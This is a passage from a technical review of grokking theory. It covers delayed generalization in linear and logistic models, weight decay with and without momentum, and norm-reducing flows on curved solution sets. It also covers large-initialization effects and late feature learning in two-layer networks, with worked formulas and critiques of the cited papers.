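Here t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Suppose the boundary starts too far to the right. The training error becomes zero when it passes x_min, the leftmost positive training example, and the test error becomes zero when it reaches g. The delay is

ln[(x_min − x̄)/(g − x̄)]

With g = 0.1, x_min = 0.3 and η = 0.01, the delay is about 160 steps if x̄ is 0.05 and about 530 if x̄ is 0.099. If x̄ is above 0.1, the boundary stops before it reaches the gap, and some new positive examples stay on the wrong side forever. As in regression, the delay becomes infinite at the point where generalization begins to fail.

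Which of these cases occurs depends on x̄, which varies randomly with the training sample. With two examples per class, the probability that the training set allows zero test error is 1 − (1 + 2g)e^(−4g), or about 20% for g = 0.1. The variance of x̄ is 1/(2N) for N examples per class, so with 200 per class the probability rises to about 95%.

In the other problem, each class fills a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The centres of the balls lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance c greater than 1, and the student separates them with a plane through the origin. With many examples, the weight along the line joining the centres settles at a rate of about c². The inputs vary much less in the other directions, where the weights decay at a rate of only 1/(D + 2). If those weights start small, the errors can disappear during the fast phase, and the delay depends on the starting values.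 Otherwise the student has to wait for the slow decay, and the delay is the same for every start:

delay ≈ ½(D + 2) ln[c²/(c² − 1)]

Žunkovič and Ilievski print c⁴/(c⁴ − 1) inside the logarithm, but their own condition for zero error leads to the expression above. For D = 10 and η = 0.01, that expression gives about 170 steps when c = 2 and about 2,400 when c = 1.01, where the balls almost touch.

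These figures are rough, because the derivation uses a simple estimate of when the student has fitted the training set. As the number of training examples grows, the examples fill each ball almost to its edge. A plane that classifies all of them correctly then makes almost no test errors, so the true delay should shrink toward zero. Žunkovič and Ilievski do not expect the formula to match experiments quantitatively, but they expect grokking times to fall into two groups, with the fast ones depending on the initial weights.

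They compared the theory with a student learning rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained only a linear classifier, on inputs passed through a fixed random feature map. For three such maps, the test error fell continuously to zero, roughly as a power of the remaining time, with an exponent below 1. In the ball model the exponent is (D + 1)/2, which is never below 1. To match the experiments, the theory therefore needs a variant, which they also derive, where the data are concentrated near the surface of the ball.

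### Logistic regression near separability

With a squared loss, the weights settle at finite values. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so some weights can grow forever. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) found that this can make the delay much longer than with a squared loss, and that the test loss can rise during the delay.

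Their two classes are centred at +μ and −μ on one informative axis, with almost no spread along it. The other d coordinates contain only noise, with a standard deviation σ times as large as μ. Let b be the weight on the informative axis and S the vector of weights on the noise, in units where the signal has size 1. The accuracy on new data is

Φ(b/(σ‖S‖))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The student generalizes perfectly only if b becomes infinitely large relative to S.

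Whether it does so depends on whether the noise coordinates alone can classify the training set. By a 1962 theorem of Wendel's, the probability that they can equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With four examples and two noise coordinates, this probability is one half. For large samples, it jumps from 0 to 1 at γ = ½. The threshold is lower than in regression because the student only has to put each example on the correct side, not match an exact value.

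Above γ = ½, gradient descent approaches the separator with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. Using the noise enlarges this margin, so S and b grow in proportion and test accuracy levels off below 100%. Below γ = ½, no combination of noise weights classifies every example correctly. S converges to a finite vector S∞, b keeps growing logarithmically with time, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

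Just below the threshold, the noise coordinates can almost fit the training set, and S∞ is very large. If σ is also large, S gets close to S∞ while b is still small. The student then fits its training examples largely through noise, and its test accuracy improves only as b catches up, which can take extremely long because b grows logarithmically. Both conditions are necessary for an arbitrarily long delay under gradient descent. In simulations with 40,000 examples and σ = 5, Beck and colleagues saw a substantial delay only when γ was just below ½.

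To calculate the time, they replaced the cloud of noise with two points on a line, at −1 and 1 − 2γ. A single noise weight can classify both correctly only if they lie on the same side of zero, which again requires γ > ½. Below the threshold, the noise weight converges to

S∞ = ln[1/(1 − 2γ)] / [2(1 − γ)]

If the noise weight is at this value from the start, the times at which the two losses reach the same small threshold have the ratio

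t_test/t_train ≈ 2 exp(½ ln²(1 − 2γ))

The ratio based on the losses is about 28 at γ = 0.45 and about 80,000 at γ = 0.495, an increase by a factor of about 2,800. The time to reach 95% test accuracy increases by a factor of only about 44 over the same range. Test accuracy reaches 95% when b is about 1.64 times S∞, so the time required grows roughly as (1 − 2γ)^(−1.64) near the threshold.

Under ordinary gradient descent, test accuracy in this model begins to rise at once, unlike in Power and colleagues' original experiments on arithmetic. Beck and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimizer, since Power and colleagues used one that adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam, which also does this, and with γ = 0.495 and σ = 1, test accuracy stayed at 50% before rising.

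The model depends more heavily on the informative axis being clean. Classifiers usually need many more examples than dimensions to generalize well, but here a single coordinate nearly determines the label. Beck and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the spread along that axis, with γ = 0.4, μ = 0.2 and noise of size 1 in the other coordinates. A spread of 0.01 made little difference. With spreads of 0.05 and 0.1, test accuracy still rose late, but it levelled off below 100% and the test loss eventually began to grow.

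Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points, where the solution that training eventually reaches changes from overfitting to generalizing. Close to such a point, the overfitting solution is only slightly unstable, so training can stay near it for a long time. The delay in the regression model diverges at γ = 1, which supports the conjecture, but they have not proved that it holds for other models.

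### A bias that drifts away and returns

In *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026) describe a delay that does not require γ to be near a threshold. They drew inputs uniformly from a cube with sides of length 10 and labelled them by which side of a plane through the origin they fell on, leaving a gap of 0.001 between the classes. The best separating plane passes through the origin, but the student has a trainable bias b that can shift its plane away from the origin.

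According to their analysis, training has three phases. At first, all the examples influence the plane. The weight vector w turns toward the correct direction, and if the classes are of equal size, the bias stays near zero. As w grows, examples far from the plane stop contributing to the gradient, and only the support vectors, the examples closest to the plane, still matter. The bias then follows

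db/dt = (1/t)(A₊e^(−b) − A₋e^b)

where A₊ and A₋ are weighted counts of the support vectors in the two classes. If the counts differ, the bias moves away from zero toward ½ ln(A₊/A₋). Das and colleagues call this phase unlearning, because the plane moves away from its best position. In the last phase, the bias levels off while the length of w continues to grow as log t. The distance of the plane from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, so the plane slowly returns.

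A shift this small affects only examples very close to the plane. Das and colleagues therefore used three test sets: ordinary examples, examples within 0.01 of the correct plane, and examples altered slightly by an adversarial attack to make the student misclassify them. They count a delay as grokking only if the test time is at least about 100 times the training time. By this standard, they found no grokking on the ordinary examples and clear grokking on the other two sets.

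| Input dimensions | Test examples | Epochs to fit the training set | Epochs to generalize | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 500,000 | 2 million | 4 |
| 2 | close to the plane | 400 | 7 million | 17,500 |
| 1,024 | ordinary | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,024 | close to the plane | 100 | 5 million | 50,000 |

Most of the difference between the ratios comes from the training times, which the test set cannot affect. The times to generalize differ by factors of only 3.5 and 5. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the role of the test set than it appears from the ratios.

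The formula for the delay is also doubtful. For a narrow gap and a strict accuracy criterion, Das and colleagues estimate the time to generalize as the square root of A₊/A₋, or of its inverse if A₋ is larger. A delay of a million epochs would require the two counts to differ by a factor of 10¹². The unequal numbers of support vectors they planted would hardly produce such an imbalance. They derive the estimate from bounds that contain another factor, which they drop when the gap is narrow. Either that factor was large in these runs or the assumptions behind the bounds did not hold.

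The experiments support the qualitative account. A greater imbalance between the support vectors pushed the bias further from zero and delayed generalization on examples near the plane. In 1,024 dimensions, the three phases were harder to tell apart. But on the adversarial examples, the delay also appeared in a student without a trainable bias, so a drifting bias cannot be the only cause of the delay.

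## Delay as slow shrinking under weight decay

Musat trained a linear model to add, using only the example 1 + 1 = 2. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), gradient descent moved the weights close to (0, 2) within about ten steps. There the model fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay kept shrinking the weights while the loss on the example kept their sum near 2, and the weights drifted to (1, 1).

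The difference w₂ − w₁ causes the delay. With two weights and one example, γ is 2. The example does not constrain this difference, so without weight decay the student would never generalize. Weight decay shrinks the difference slowly, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step.

### The ridge theorem

Xu and colleagues prove how long this takes in ridge regression. Their student multiplies d fixed features of the input by d trainable weights, and it has fewer training examples than features. It minimizes half the mean squared error plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², so one step of gradient descent is

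w(t+1) = w(t) − ηΣ(w(t) − w*) − ηλw(t)

where Σ is the covariance of the training features. Split w into a part w∥, which lies in the space spanned by the training examples, and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it. Σ has no effect on the perpendicular part, which leaves

w⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t w⊥(0)

The other part, w∥, approaches its final value at least as fast as (1 − ην_min − ηλ)^t, where ν_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ. The training loss depends only on w∥, but the test loss also depends on w⊥. If λ is much smaller than ν_min, the student fits its data long before w⊥ has shrunk.

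The theorem has three stages. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is at most c, with c ≥ ε. The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s. With high probability, the student first fits its data early:

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖w(0)‖²/ε) / (2ην_min)

Its test loss then stays high for a long time:

t₂ ≥ ln[(d − n)s² / (2(√(c/κ) + ‖w*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

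Finally, the test loss falls below ε and stays there. In these formulas, b is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance over all possible inputs.

The bound on t₂ follows from comparing the length of w⊥ at the start and at t₂. The test loss is at least κ‖w − w*‖², so it cannot reach c until ‖w⊥‖ is at most √(c/κ) + ‖w*‖. At the start, ‖w⊥‖² is almost certainly at least (d − n)s²/2, and each step shrinks w⊥ only by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The 4 in the denominator can be replaced by 2.02 when ηλ is at most 0.01.

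Most of the theorem's conditions ensure that this gap appears. The surplus of features, d − n, must be large compared with both ‖w*‖²/s² and c/(κs²), so that the student's initial weight vector is much longer than the teacher's and the test loss starts high. Weight decay must be weak enough to preserve the fit, with λ at most of order ε/‖w*‖² and also at most of order b√ε/‖w*‖. The learning rate must be below 1/(λ + b²).

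The number of examples matters only for the last stage, where it must be at least of order b⁴‖w*‖⁴/ε². With that many examples, the training and test losses are nearly equal for every weight vector whose norm is at most the teacher's. The weights that minimize the ridge objective always satisfy this bound, so a low training loss guarantees that their test loss is also low.

### One case in numbers

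In their default experiment, Xu and colleagues used 1,000 independent Gaussian features with variance 1/1,000, 100 examples and a teacher of length 1. They set s = 1, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, and used 0.01 as the threshold for both losses. For such features, ν_min is about 0.0047. A version of the bounds adapted to Gaussian features gives

t₁ ≤ ln(14 × 1,000/0.01) / (2 × 0.0047) ≈ 1,500 steps

t₂ ≥ ln(900/80) / (2.02 × 0.0001) ≈ 12,000 steps

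The delay is therefore at least about 10,500 steps. Both bounds are loose. Solving the equations for a typical sample shows that the model fits the training data after about 200 steps and reaches a test loss of 0.01 after about 23,000.

The measured times changed with the settings as the bounds predict. Halving λ doubles t₂ and hardly affects t₁. Doubling s adds about 6,900 steps to the bound on t₂ but only about 150 to the bound on t₁, so larger initial weights lengthen the delay. Using fewer examples also lengthens it, because the student fits them sooner. Adding features made little difference to either time.

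The drop in test loss in this experiment greatly overstates how much the student learns about the teacher. The student starts with a test loss of about 1, almost all of it due to its own random weights. By the end, w⊥ is close to zero and the student has recovered only the part of the teacher that lies in the space of the training examples, about a tenth of the teacher's squared length. Its final test loss is about 0.0009. A function that always outputs zero has a test loss of ‖w*‖²/1,000 = 0.001, which is already ten times below the threshold. During the delay, weight decay shrinks the student's initial weights, and the student learns almost nothing more about the teacher.

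The experiment also uses far too few examples for the theorem to guarantee generalization. It uses 100, while the constants in the proof require roughly 200 million for a guarantee at 95% confidence. If the features vary equally in every direction, even the zero function would meet that guarantee. The total variance of the features is at most b², and there are more features than examples, so each feature's variance is below b²/n. When n is as large as the theorem requires, the zero function therefore always has a test loss below ε. The theorem can guarantee real learning only when the features vary unequally and the teacher relies on those that vary most.

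The test loss in this model also decays from the first steps, roughly as e^(−2ηλt), and looks flat only on a logarithmic time axis. Xu and colleagues obtained a plateau the same way Levi and colleagues did, by measuring the share of predictions within a fixed error. They saw a similar delay with noisy labels, a case the theorem does not cover. They warn that when the student cannot represent the teacher exactly, making weight decay arbitrarily small may prevent generalization altogether.

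### Momentum and two kinds of weight decay

Most practical training uses momentum, in which each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the linear model exactly for this case. In a direction that the training data leave free, the only gradient comes from the penalty, and the weight q in that direction obeys

q(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)q(t) − βq(t−1)

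Trying q(t) = ρ^t turns this into a quadratic equation for ρ. For weak weight decay, its larger root is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so shrinking q from q₀ to a small value ε takes about

(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(q₀/ε)

steps. Momentum shortens the wait because it repeats every push from weight decay in later steps, with strengths β, β² and so on. Together with the original push, these add up to 1/(1 − β) times its size.

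This holds only if the penalty is part of the loss (coupled L2 regularization). Decoupled weight decay subtracts ηλw from the weights without passing it through the momentum term, so the weights still shrink at a rate of ηλ. The two methods are identical in plain gradient descent, but with momentum their rates differ by a factor of about 1/(1 − β). Kim measured both rates at η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95.

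| Form of weight decay | Approximate rate | Measured rate per step | Steps to shrink a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled L2 | ηλ/(1 − β) | 0.00208 | about 2,200 |
| Decoupled | ηλ | 0.00010 | about 46,000 |

In the ridge example above, adding momentum of 0.9 would cut the 23,000-step delay to about 2,300 steps with coupled L2 regularization but leave it nearly unchanged with decoupled decay. Two experiments with the same nominal λ can therefore have very different delays.

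Kim also separates free directions that affect predictions on new inputs from those that affect no predictions. In a model with 60 weights, 20-dimensional inputs and eight training examples, eight directions affect the training predictions, 12 affect only predictions on new inputs, and 40 affect no predictions. All 52 free directions shrink at the same rate, but only the 12 contribute to the delay. After the model had fitted its data, multiplying the weights in those 12 directions by a constant shifted the time of generalization by the predicted amount without changing the training predictions. Because the model is deterministic and exactly solved, this test checks the algebra and the code more than the theory's relevance to neural networks.

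The analysis does not guarantee that the test loss improves. Suppose that in one free direction the student's weight starts at 3 and the teacher's is 1. Weight decay takes the student's weight to 0, so the squared error falls from 4 to 0 as the weight reaches 1, then rises to 1 as the weight approaches 0. In Kim's formula, the test loss minus its final value has the form Aρ^t + Bρ^(2t) late in training. B is never negative, but A can have either sign, so the test loss can approach its final value from below. A is zero only if the test loss is stationary along the free directions at the final weights, which depends on the data.

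To test the prediction outside the linear model, Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, starting from weights five times the standard size. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90% after about 10,500. Kim also tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time taken grew as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01. This is close to the predicted exponent of 1, although every run used the same initial weights and training examples.

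The test loss matched the theory less well. Late in training it fell at 0.00045 per step, 25% slower than the 0.0006 that Kim compares it with. If A were zero, the theory would predict 0.0012, and the gap would be much larger. The weights in the free directions identified at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly still. Kim infers that those directions rotated as the network learned new features, which cannot happen in a linear model.

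### Curved sets of solutions

In a linear model, the weights that fit the training data form a flat set, and the free directions are the same everywhere on it. In a network, the set is usually curved. For example, if a model multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are trainable, and the data require ab = 1, the solutions lie on a hyperbola, so the free direction changes from point to point.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, work out how weight decay moves a model along such a set. They study the flow

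dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

for a general smooth training loss F, as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, and this path ends on a set M of critical points, where ∇F is zero. The effect of weight decay becomes visible only at times of order 1/λ. Measured in the slow time τ = λt, the weights then follow

dw/dτ = −P_w w

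where P_w is the projection onto the directions tangent to M at w. Weight decay pulls the weights toward the origin, and the training loss cancels the part of the pull that would take them off M. What remains is the direction within M that reduces ‖w‖ fastest. Mathematicians call such a motion on a curved surface a Riemannian gradient flow. On a flat set, P_w is constant and the equation gives the exponential decay of ridge regression.

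The proof assumes that the path without weight decay stays bounded, which excludes classifiers whose weights grow without limit once they separate the training data. It also assumes that M is a smooth surface of local minima and that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed positive amount in every direction leading off M. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the weights approach points where the norm is stationary along M, and these may not have the smallest norm. If the slow flow leads to a strict local minimum of the norm on M, a network with small enough λ ends up close to that minimum.

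Boursier and colleagues state that this result is about optimization and does not by itself imply a better test loss. On the hyperbola ab = 1, for example, weight decay shrinks a² − b² as e^(−2λt), so a model that starts at (4, ¼) moves along the curve toward (1, 1). Its squared norm falls from about 16 to 2, but ab stays at 1, so its predictions don't change.

They also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The linear model of Levi and colleagues with γ just below 1 is a counterexample, at least if a long gap between two loss thresholds counts as grokking.

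Musat reaches a similar description for networks that already fit their data under a squared loss. When the network starts from such a fit, its total loss is just the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where w is the weights at that point. Gradient flow never increases the total loss, so the training loss can never exceed this initial value, and a small λ keeps the network near the zero-loss set. Close to this set, the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to it. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any tangent direction is at most proportional to the distance from the set.

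Weight decay then controls the motion because, along the set, it pushes with a force of order λ, while the gradient of the training loss has a component of only order λ². The full gradient is of order λ, since weight decay holds the network at a distance of order λ from the set.

This argument fails at any singular points of the zero-loss set, such as crossings. Musat proves that for a smooth network and almost every choice of targets, the set has no such points. But a task like modular addition has one particular set of targets, which could be an exception. The proof also doesn't cover his experiments, which used ReLU networks, because their hidden units output max(0, x), which is not smooth.

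In those experiments, he trained small networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the norm fastest. The two agreed most closely as the networks began to generalize. This supports the idea that norm reduction drives late generalization, but the theory also predicts close agreement throughout the plateau.

### Large initial weights and a sharp change

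Test accuracy in grokking often jumps, even though exponential decay is gradual. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that large initial weights can make the change sharp. The proof considers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by r multiplies the output by r^H for some fixed H. Training starts from weights s·w̄, where s is large and w̄ is a fixed vector for which the output is zero.

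In the early phase, weight decay shrinks the weights but barely changes their direction:

w(t) ≈ s e^(−λt) w̄

The output responds to a small change of direction in proportion to (s e^(−λt))^H. While this factor is huge, a tiny turn is enough to fit the training data, and the network predicts like a kernel method with the features it had at initialization. In ordinary lazy training the weights hardly move, but here they may shrink by orders of magnitude and still keep those features. The factor falls to about 1 at

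t = (1/λ) ln s

after which the network can fit the data only by changing direction substantially.

For any fixed fraction a between 0 and 1, Lyu and colleagues prove that the network still makes the kernel predictions at time (1 − a)(ln s)/λ. But at some moments between (ln s)/λ and (1 + a)(ln s)/λ, its weights are close to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution. The problem being optimized is to fit the data with the smallest norm in regression, and to maximize the margin in classification. The result holds in the limit of large s, with λ shrinking as a power of s.

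Ridge regression has the same timescale, because w⊥ starts with a size proportional to s and takes about (ln s)/λ to shrink to order 1. But in ridge regression the random part of the predictions shrinks throughout this time, whereas in this theorem the predictions stay at the kernel solution until the change, so the test loss has a real plateau.

"Sharp" here means short compared with the wait before the transition. At s = 100, ln s is only 4.6, so a change lasting 1/λ would still be more than a fifth as long as the wait. The slow drift that Boursier and colleagues describe is therefore compatible with a sharp transition when s is large enough.

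Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, which gives a timescale 1/(ηλ) of 5 million steps. The network fitted the training data within a million steps and jumped to perfect test accuracy after about ten times as many. Increasing the initial weights a hundredfold or reducing λ delayed the jump, while too much weight decay eventually destroyed the fit to the training data. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but less abruptly.

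### When a smaller norm generalizes better

The example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number", for which the correct weights are (0, 2). If that had been the rule, Musat's student would have generalized almost immediately, and weight decay would then have moved it to (1, 1). The slow phase helps only if the teacher resembles the low-norm solution more than the early one.

Lyu and colleagues produced both outcomes with a diagonal linear network, the model that Nishiyama and Imaizumi study with DMFT. This network is a linear classifier that stores each coefficient as u² − v². A coefficient w_k requires u² + v² to be at least |w_k|, so minimizing the norm of the weights minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favors classifiers that use few inputs. The early kernel solution instead maximizes the Euclidean margin, which does not favor such classifiers.

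A network was trained on 256 examples whose labels depended on only three of 100,000 inputs. It quickly fitted the training examples but failed on new ones, and much later it reached 100% test accuracy. Ignoring constants, standard bounds guarantee that the early solution generalizes with about 300,000 training examples and the late one with about 100. Fewer examples may be enough, so the early solution's failure with 256 is an experimental result that the bounds don't prove.

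When the classes were instead separated by a wide Euclidean margin and the network had 32 examples, it reached perfect test accuracy early, but with longer training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking, and their theorem covers both this and grokking. The two runs use different data but reach the two solutions in the same order.

For models that are nonlinear in their weights, the closest result to a full proof is for matrix completion, the task of filling in a low-rank matrix from some of its entries. If the model stores the matrix as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, a small norm of U and V favors a small sum of singular values and hence a low rank. Lyu and colleagues prove that when U and V start as large multiples of the identity matrix, the early solution matches every observed entry and puts zero everywhere else. This solution generalizes badly unless the missing entries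 are near zero.

They also prove that gradient flow eventually recovers the matrix, with an error that goes to zero as λ does. This requires the matrix's information to be spread evenly over its rows and, for a d × d matrix, the number of observed entries to be at least of order d ln² d. The theorem doesn't bound how long recovery takes, so they have not proved that it happens near (ln s)/λ.

In an experiment, they filled in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The training loss became small after about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. With s = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula gives (ln 10)/(ηλ), or about 230,000 steps. This is too low by a factor of about four, which is unsurprising because the formula assumes a very large s.

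Boursier and colleagues saw the same sequence when completing a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. By about t = 1, the model fitted the observed entries with a matrix that had many large singular values. From about t = 100, all but three of these values decayed toward zero, and by t = 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. Their proof for this problem covers only full-rank factor matrices, so it does not extend to the low-rank solution the run reached.

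They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a teacher curve made of three ReLUs. The network fitted the points by t = 1, but its curve matched the teacher poorly until its norm had fallen, and was much closer by about t = 100,000. Networks of this kind with small norms are thought to produce curves with few kinks, like the teacher. If the teacher had many kinks between the training points, there would be no reason to expect the same improvement.

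## Delay as late feature learning in a two-layer network

In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, a network with large initial weights predicts like a kernel method until weight decay ends this phase. Kumar and colleagues show that a network can also leave the kernel phase without weight decay. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent. It first fits the training data with its initial features and generalizes later, once those features have adapted to the target. Its weights grow during training, so shrinking weights cannot explain the delay.

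### A quadratic teacher and a partly linear student

The student has m hidden neurons and an output scale α:

f(x) = (α/m) Σ φ(w_i·x), with φ(h) = h + (k/2)h²

The teacher is purely quadratic, y(x) = ½(w*·x)². Training changes only the hidden weights w_i, and the output weights all stay at 1. Each of the d input coordinates is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d.

Substituting φ into the sum shows that the output depends on the weights only through their mean w̄ = (1/m)Σw_i and the matrix M = (1/m)Σw_iw_iᵀ:

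f(x) = αw̄·x + (αk/2)xᵀMx

To match the teacher, the student has to cancel its linear part and align its quadratic part with w*. Two neurons are enough to do this. If w₁ = w*/√(αk) and w₂ = −w₁, then w̄ = 0, M = w*w*ᵀ/(αk), and the output is exactly ½(w*·x)².

The NTK follows from the gradient of the output with respect to w_i, which is (α/m)(1 + k w_i·x)x. Taking dot products and summing over the neurons gives, apart from a constant factor,

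K(x, x′) = (x·x′)[1 + k w̄·(x + x′) + k² xᵀMx′]

In a wide network with standard Gaussian initial weights, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix. The initial kernel is therefore

K₀(x, x′) = x·x′ + k²(x·x′)²

Averaging K₀(x, x′) times an eigenfunction over x returns the same function of x′, multiplied by its eigenvalue. Linear functions, such as a single coordinate x_i, have eigenvalue 1/d. A product x_ix_j with i ≠ j has eigenvalue 2k²/d². (The main text of the paper prints 2k/d², but the derivation in its appendix gives 2k²/d².) Nearly all other quadratic functions share this eigenvalue. The exception is |x|², whose eigenvalue is about k²/d.

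A lazy network learns each eigenfunction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. With d = 100 and k = 0.5, it learns linear functions 200 times as fast as most quadratic ones, although the teacher has no linear part.

### Between d and d² examples

If |w*|² = d, so that w*·x has variance 1, the teacher splits into two parts:

½(w*·x)² = ½|x|² + ½[(w*·x)² − |x|²]

A kernel method can learn the first part from about d examples. But in high dimensions |x|² is close to 1 for almost every input, so this part is close to the teacher's average output. The second part, whose eigenvalue is 2k²/d², contains all the information about the direction of w*. Kumar and colleagues estimate the number of examples a kernel needs as the inverse of the eigenvalue, which gives d²/(2k²).

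The factor d² comes from the number of coefficients a kernel method must estimate. It fits a separate coefficient for each product of two coordinates and cannot exploit their all being determined by a single vector. For d = 100, that means 5,050 coefficients, while w* contains only 100 numbers. The dependence on k is less certain. Changing k rescales almost all the quadratic eigenvalues together, so a kernel fit continued to zero training error should need about d²/2 examples for any moderate k, and a small k mainly makes that fit slower.

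A network that changes its features only has to find w*. Kumar and colleagues cite results that two-layer networks can do this with a number of examples proportional to d, although for a quadratic target, training on each example once was known to require about d log d. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* when reusing the data removes the logarithm. They study a single neuron that shares the teacher's activation. Reusing the data doesn't help if the activation is an exact square and training maximizes the correlation between outputs and labels, but if the square is cut off at large values, about d examples are enough to find a direction that overlaps with w*. They also prove that with a squared loss and small initial weights, about d examples and log d steps recover w* exactly, up to sign.

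A lazy network therefore cannot generalize on this task with between roughly d and d² examples, but a network that learns features can. Kumar and colleagues expect grokking in this range if the features change late.

They also want a measure of how well the initial features suit tasks other than this one. They use the kernel-task alignment

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²)

where y is the vector of test labels, K₀ is the matrix of initial kernel values between test inputs, and ‖K₀‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The alignment is high when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. In the polynomial model it increases with k.

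### Three sources of test error

The student's error on an input is ½xᵀ(w*w*ᵀ − αkM)x − αw̄·x. Averaging its square over Gaussian inputs gives the test loss exactly:

¼[(|w*|² − αk Tr M)/d]² + ‖w*w*ᵀ − αkM‖²/(2d²) + α²|w̄|²/d

The first term is zero when the quadratic part of the output has the right overall size. The second, the misalignment error, is zero only when M points entirely along w* and has the right size. The third measures the linear part that the student still has to cancel. For a wide network with |w*|² = d and small αk, the three terms start at about ¼, ½ and 0. Rescaling M can remove the first term, but the misalignment error stays near ½ until M turns toward w*.

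The linear term causes the early rise in test loss. The teacher gives the same output for x and −x, so its labels have no true correlation with any linear function. But a finite training set contains accidental correlations, and the network fits them first because linear functions have large eigenvalues. Fitting them raises the test loss, as fitting noisy labels does in linear regression. At γ = ½, a purely linear student trained to convergence on these labels would have about twice the test loss of a student that always outputs zero.

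In Kumar and colleagues' run, the linear term grew first and raised the test loss. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the misalignment error began to fall and the linear term shrank. Together, these two changes produced the late drop in test loss.

The same decomposition explains the effect of sample size. With 50 training examples, the linear term made the test loss worse than chance, and the network did not generalize. With 120 examples, the linear term rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the term stayed low throughout, and the network generalized without a marked delay.

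### Output scale and initial alignment

To compare different values of α, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the network's initial output from its predictions and divided the learning rate by α², so that early training ran at the same speed for every α. Raising α lengthened the delay continuously, and a small α removed it. At very large α the test loss stayed high, because the network hardly moved away from the kernel solution.

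Increasing the initialization size s had much the same effect as increasing α. The final test loss and the relative distance the weights moved depended approximately on s²α, so dividing α by four roughly offset doubling s. Kumar and colleagues infer that large initial weights delay generalization by making training lazy.

A smaller k also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. In nearly lazy training, the squared distance the weights must travel to fit the training labels is about yᵀK₀⁻¹y, now computed on the training set. This distance is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors of K₀ with small eigenvalues. The weights may then travel so far that the lazy approximation fails and the network has to learn features. In another test, Kumar and colleagues added a small part of the final solution to the initial weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared.

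The delay also appeared when they trained the output weights, gave the teacher several directions, or used polynomials of higher degree with more data. They report that α also controls the delay on handwritten digits and in a small transformer, and that relabelling random inputs to lower the alignment can produce a delay.

The account requires some training error to remain after the early fit. Without weight decay, the gradient is zero once the network fits every training example exactly, so its features would stop changing. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the early fit as imperfect. They don't derive how many examples the transition requires or when it happens. The transition can be gradual, as was the improvement in the representations that Chou and colleagues tracked.

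### Mean-field equations for the two losses

*Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) derives how the two losses change over time. It uses DMFT in the limit where n and d grow with γ = d/n and the number of neurons m fixed. The input coordinates then behave like independent copies of one another, so the md weights reduce to 2m + 1 random processes: a typical weight and an error signal for each neuron, and the teacher's value w*·x.

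Correlation functions and response functions describe these processes. Correlation functions give the similarity between two quantities at two times, such as the weights of two neurons, or the overlap of a neuron with the teacher. Response functions give the effect at time t of a small perturbation at an earlier time s. The processes and the functions determine each other, so Bordelon and colleagues solved for both by iteration. They started from the solution for unlimited data, simulated 8,000 random samples, updated the functions and repeated, usually 20 to 50 times.

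The equations separate what the network has learned in general from what it has memorized about one example. If x is a training example, the input h_i = w_i·x that it gives neuron i is

h_i(t) = u_i(t) + γ Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ R_ij(t, s) g_j(s) ds

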